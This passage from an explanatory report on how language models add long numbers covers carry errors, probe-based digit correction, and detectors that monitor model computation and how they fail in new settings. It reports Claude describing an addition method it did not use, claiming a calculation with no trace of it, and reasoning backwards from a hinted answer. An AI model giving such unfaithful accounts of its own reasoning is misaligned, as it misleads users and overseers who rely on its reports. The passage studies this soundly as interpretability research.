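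Another explanation for these errors, which Bie and colleagues cite from earlier work by Baeumel and colleagues, is that the models fail to anticipate chains of carries. A model that used only the next column to predict a carry would also fail mostly when $\Phi$ is near a whole number. Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing sums in which the next column adds up to 9 but $\Phi$ differs. With $\sigma = 0.05$, noise predicts an error rate of 4% at $\Phi = 0.91$ and 42% at $\Phi = 0.99$, while a model that used only the next column would have the same error rate at both.

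The probes mostly read the residual stream, so these results don't show that feedforward layers compute the carry. When Wen and colleagues probed the outputs of attention and feedforward layers separately, information about the carry rose most sharply in the attention outputs, and the feedforward outputs mostly followed. Attention may therefore gather the carry in Qwen3-4B.

### Correcting digits with a consistency check

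Wen and colleagues used these quantities to correct the model's digits as it generates them. One probe reads the column sum and another estimates $\Phi$. The method accepts every carry that results from rounding down a value within 0.1 of the estimate, and it keeps the model's digit if the column sum plus an accepted carry gives that digit. Suppose the column sum is 5. If the estimate is 1.51, the method accepts only a carry of 1 and replaces any digit other than 6. If the estimate is 0.95, it accepts a carry of 0 or 1, so it keeps either a 5 or a 6.

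For Qwen3-4B, the check raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%. It fixed 30% of the wrong digits and kept 98% of the right ones. The table shows the share of whole answers that were correct, along with the results of simply writing the digit that a probe reads as correct:

| Model | Unaided | Consistency check | Probe's digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 32.4% | 30.0% |
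| Gemma 3 4B | 31.7% | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, 12-digit numbers | 56.3% | 57.1% | 64.4% |

Without the margin of 0.1, the check fixed 44% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits but made so many right ones wrong that only 23.2% of whole answers were correct, fewer than with no check. With the margin, however, the check misses many of the errors that the noise theory describes, because both digits are plausible near a threshold. At the fifth digit, it fixed 96 of the 657 off-by-one errors and 12 of the 48 others. The gains are evidence that useful information remains in the vector, but they are too small to make the answers reliable.

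Re-prompting did worse. Wen and colleagues adapted Sun and colleagues' method to single digits of these long sums, and it fixed 0.08% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B and 17.6% in Gemma 3 4B.

### Claude's explanation of its addition

Asking a model how it did a calculation is an easier way to check it, but the answer may not describe the mechanism the model used. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the school method of adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers traced a different mechanism, which combines a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of its last digit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of adding.

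The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, so Claude might also carry a 1 in some part the researchers didn't see. Claude's explanation is poor evidence that it does, because a model trained on school explanations could write the same words regardless of how it computed the answer.

Someone who trusted Claude's explanation of how it adds could choose the wrong sums to test. If Claude carried digits as it describes, its mistakes should be most common in sums that need a carry. But a method that combines a last digit with a size estimate could give 76 or 96 for 32 + 54 instead of 86, even though this sum needs no carry. GPT-J's answers are often off by ten in this way.

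The steps a model writes before its answer are more useful than an explanation given afterwards, because later steps can use the numbers already in the text. The written steps can still be misleading. Anthropic found that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, it computed the square root of 64 on the way, as its written steps indicated. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer.

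Training may make self-reports more accurate. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to give explanations that match the results of interpretability experiments, and reports evidence that the models use access to their own mechanisms. However, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, models begin to give accurate self-reports long after they perform the task well, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that self-reports are often inaccurate. So a model's skill at arithmetic is not a reason to trust its description of how it does arithmetic.

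### How far a sample of tests extends

If a model gets 300 random sums right, a tester can be about 95% confident that it gets fewer than 1% of such sums wrong. This holds whether the model looks answers up or computes them, provided that later sums come from the same source. But there are a million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999, so the model could still get nearly 10,000 sums wrong, and the test doesn't show which ones.

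The lookup and computational accounts suggest different places to look for errors. If the model uses a table of whole sums, any untested entry could be wrong. If it uses a table of last digits, a hundred well-chosen sums can test every entry. If it estimates carries with some noise, the riskiest sums are those where $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, and a tester can construct them. In 5,555 + 4,444 = 9,999, for example, no column produces a carry, but adding 1 to either number changes every digit of the answer. Random tests rarely include such cases. For two long random numbers, $\Phi$ at a given digit is within 0.001 of 1 only about 0.2% of the time, so more than half of all random samples of 300 sums would contain no such case at that digit.

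Knowing the mechanism also lets testers predict accuracy on longer sums. In random sums of two 100-digit numbers, about 20 columns are close carries. If tests on shorter sums show that a model fails at 0.5% of close carries, it should get about 90% of these long sums right, provided it makes no other errors. Models often do make other errors. According to Bie and colleagues, most of GPT-5's errors came from lining the two numbers up wrongly, and it did better when their length was a multiple of three, probably because its tokenizer groups digits in threes. A good result on 60-digit numbers would therefore not reliably predict the result on 61-digit ones.

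### Monitors in unfamiliar settings

A monitor that reads a model's calculation should work in bare sums, stories and code if the model uses the same calculation for all three, but each format may need its own monitor if the model has a separate table for each. Sun and colleagues' detectors keep some of their accuracy in free text but lose much of it, which falls between these two cases. This is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because a detector can also fail by relying on something that accompanies errors only in its training data. Even the heuristic neurons that Llama 3 models share across formats often change their apparent roles.

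Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built a detector that examines feedforward computation. They used transcoders to draw a graph of the active features for each step of a worked solution by Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier then predicted whether the step was correct from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features and their influence. The main score is the chance that the classifier rates a random wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a random right one, so guessing gives 50%. On arithmetic with several operations it scored 92.5%, compared with 76.5% for the best method based on the model's output scores and 54% for simple probes on averaged internal vectors. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of the right ones.

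When the detector was trained on this arithmetic and tested on GSM8K word problems, it scored only 57.0%, below the 62.6% of the output-based method. When it was trained on several kinds of problem together, it scored 90.5% on arithmetic and 70.6% on GSM8K. But mixed training requires labelled errors from each kind of problem, so it helps little with kinds that nobody anticipated.

In one example, Llama had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After finding that 5 + 9 is 14, it wrote 7 × 14 = 98, when it should first have added 7 to 14. Zhao and colleagues set one multiplication feature in the last layer to zero, and the model then did the addition first and reached the right answer, 147. A probe that compares a written product with the correct one would have missed this mistake, because 7 × 14 is 98.

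In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes to tell whether a stated equation is true. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, worked well on new equations of that kind, but was much less accurate with two operations and even less accurate with three. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before the equation also changed the direction that the probes found, though the original arithmetic probes kept much of their accuracy. They did not measure whether the model could solve the longer equations, so in some cases its vectors may not have contained the correct answer.

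*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) and *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) both compare correctness probes across tasks and report that their directions are mostly close to perpendicular. One exception is the one-operation probe of Poulis and colleagues, which also worked well on simple statements about cities. Developers who reuse a monitor therefore have to test it in each new setting.

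When a sum appears in the text, a calculator is a better check than any of these detectors. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely made mistakes when Bie and colleagues let it run code, and its remaining errors came from not using the code or miscopying the result. Detectors would be more useful where the text contains no explicit sum, as in the journal citations that Claude completes. The existing ones are not ready for this, because Wen and colleagues knew in advance which digit of which sum each vector belonged to, and Sun and colleagues needed another language model to find the numbers in free-form solutions, even though the additions were written out.
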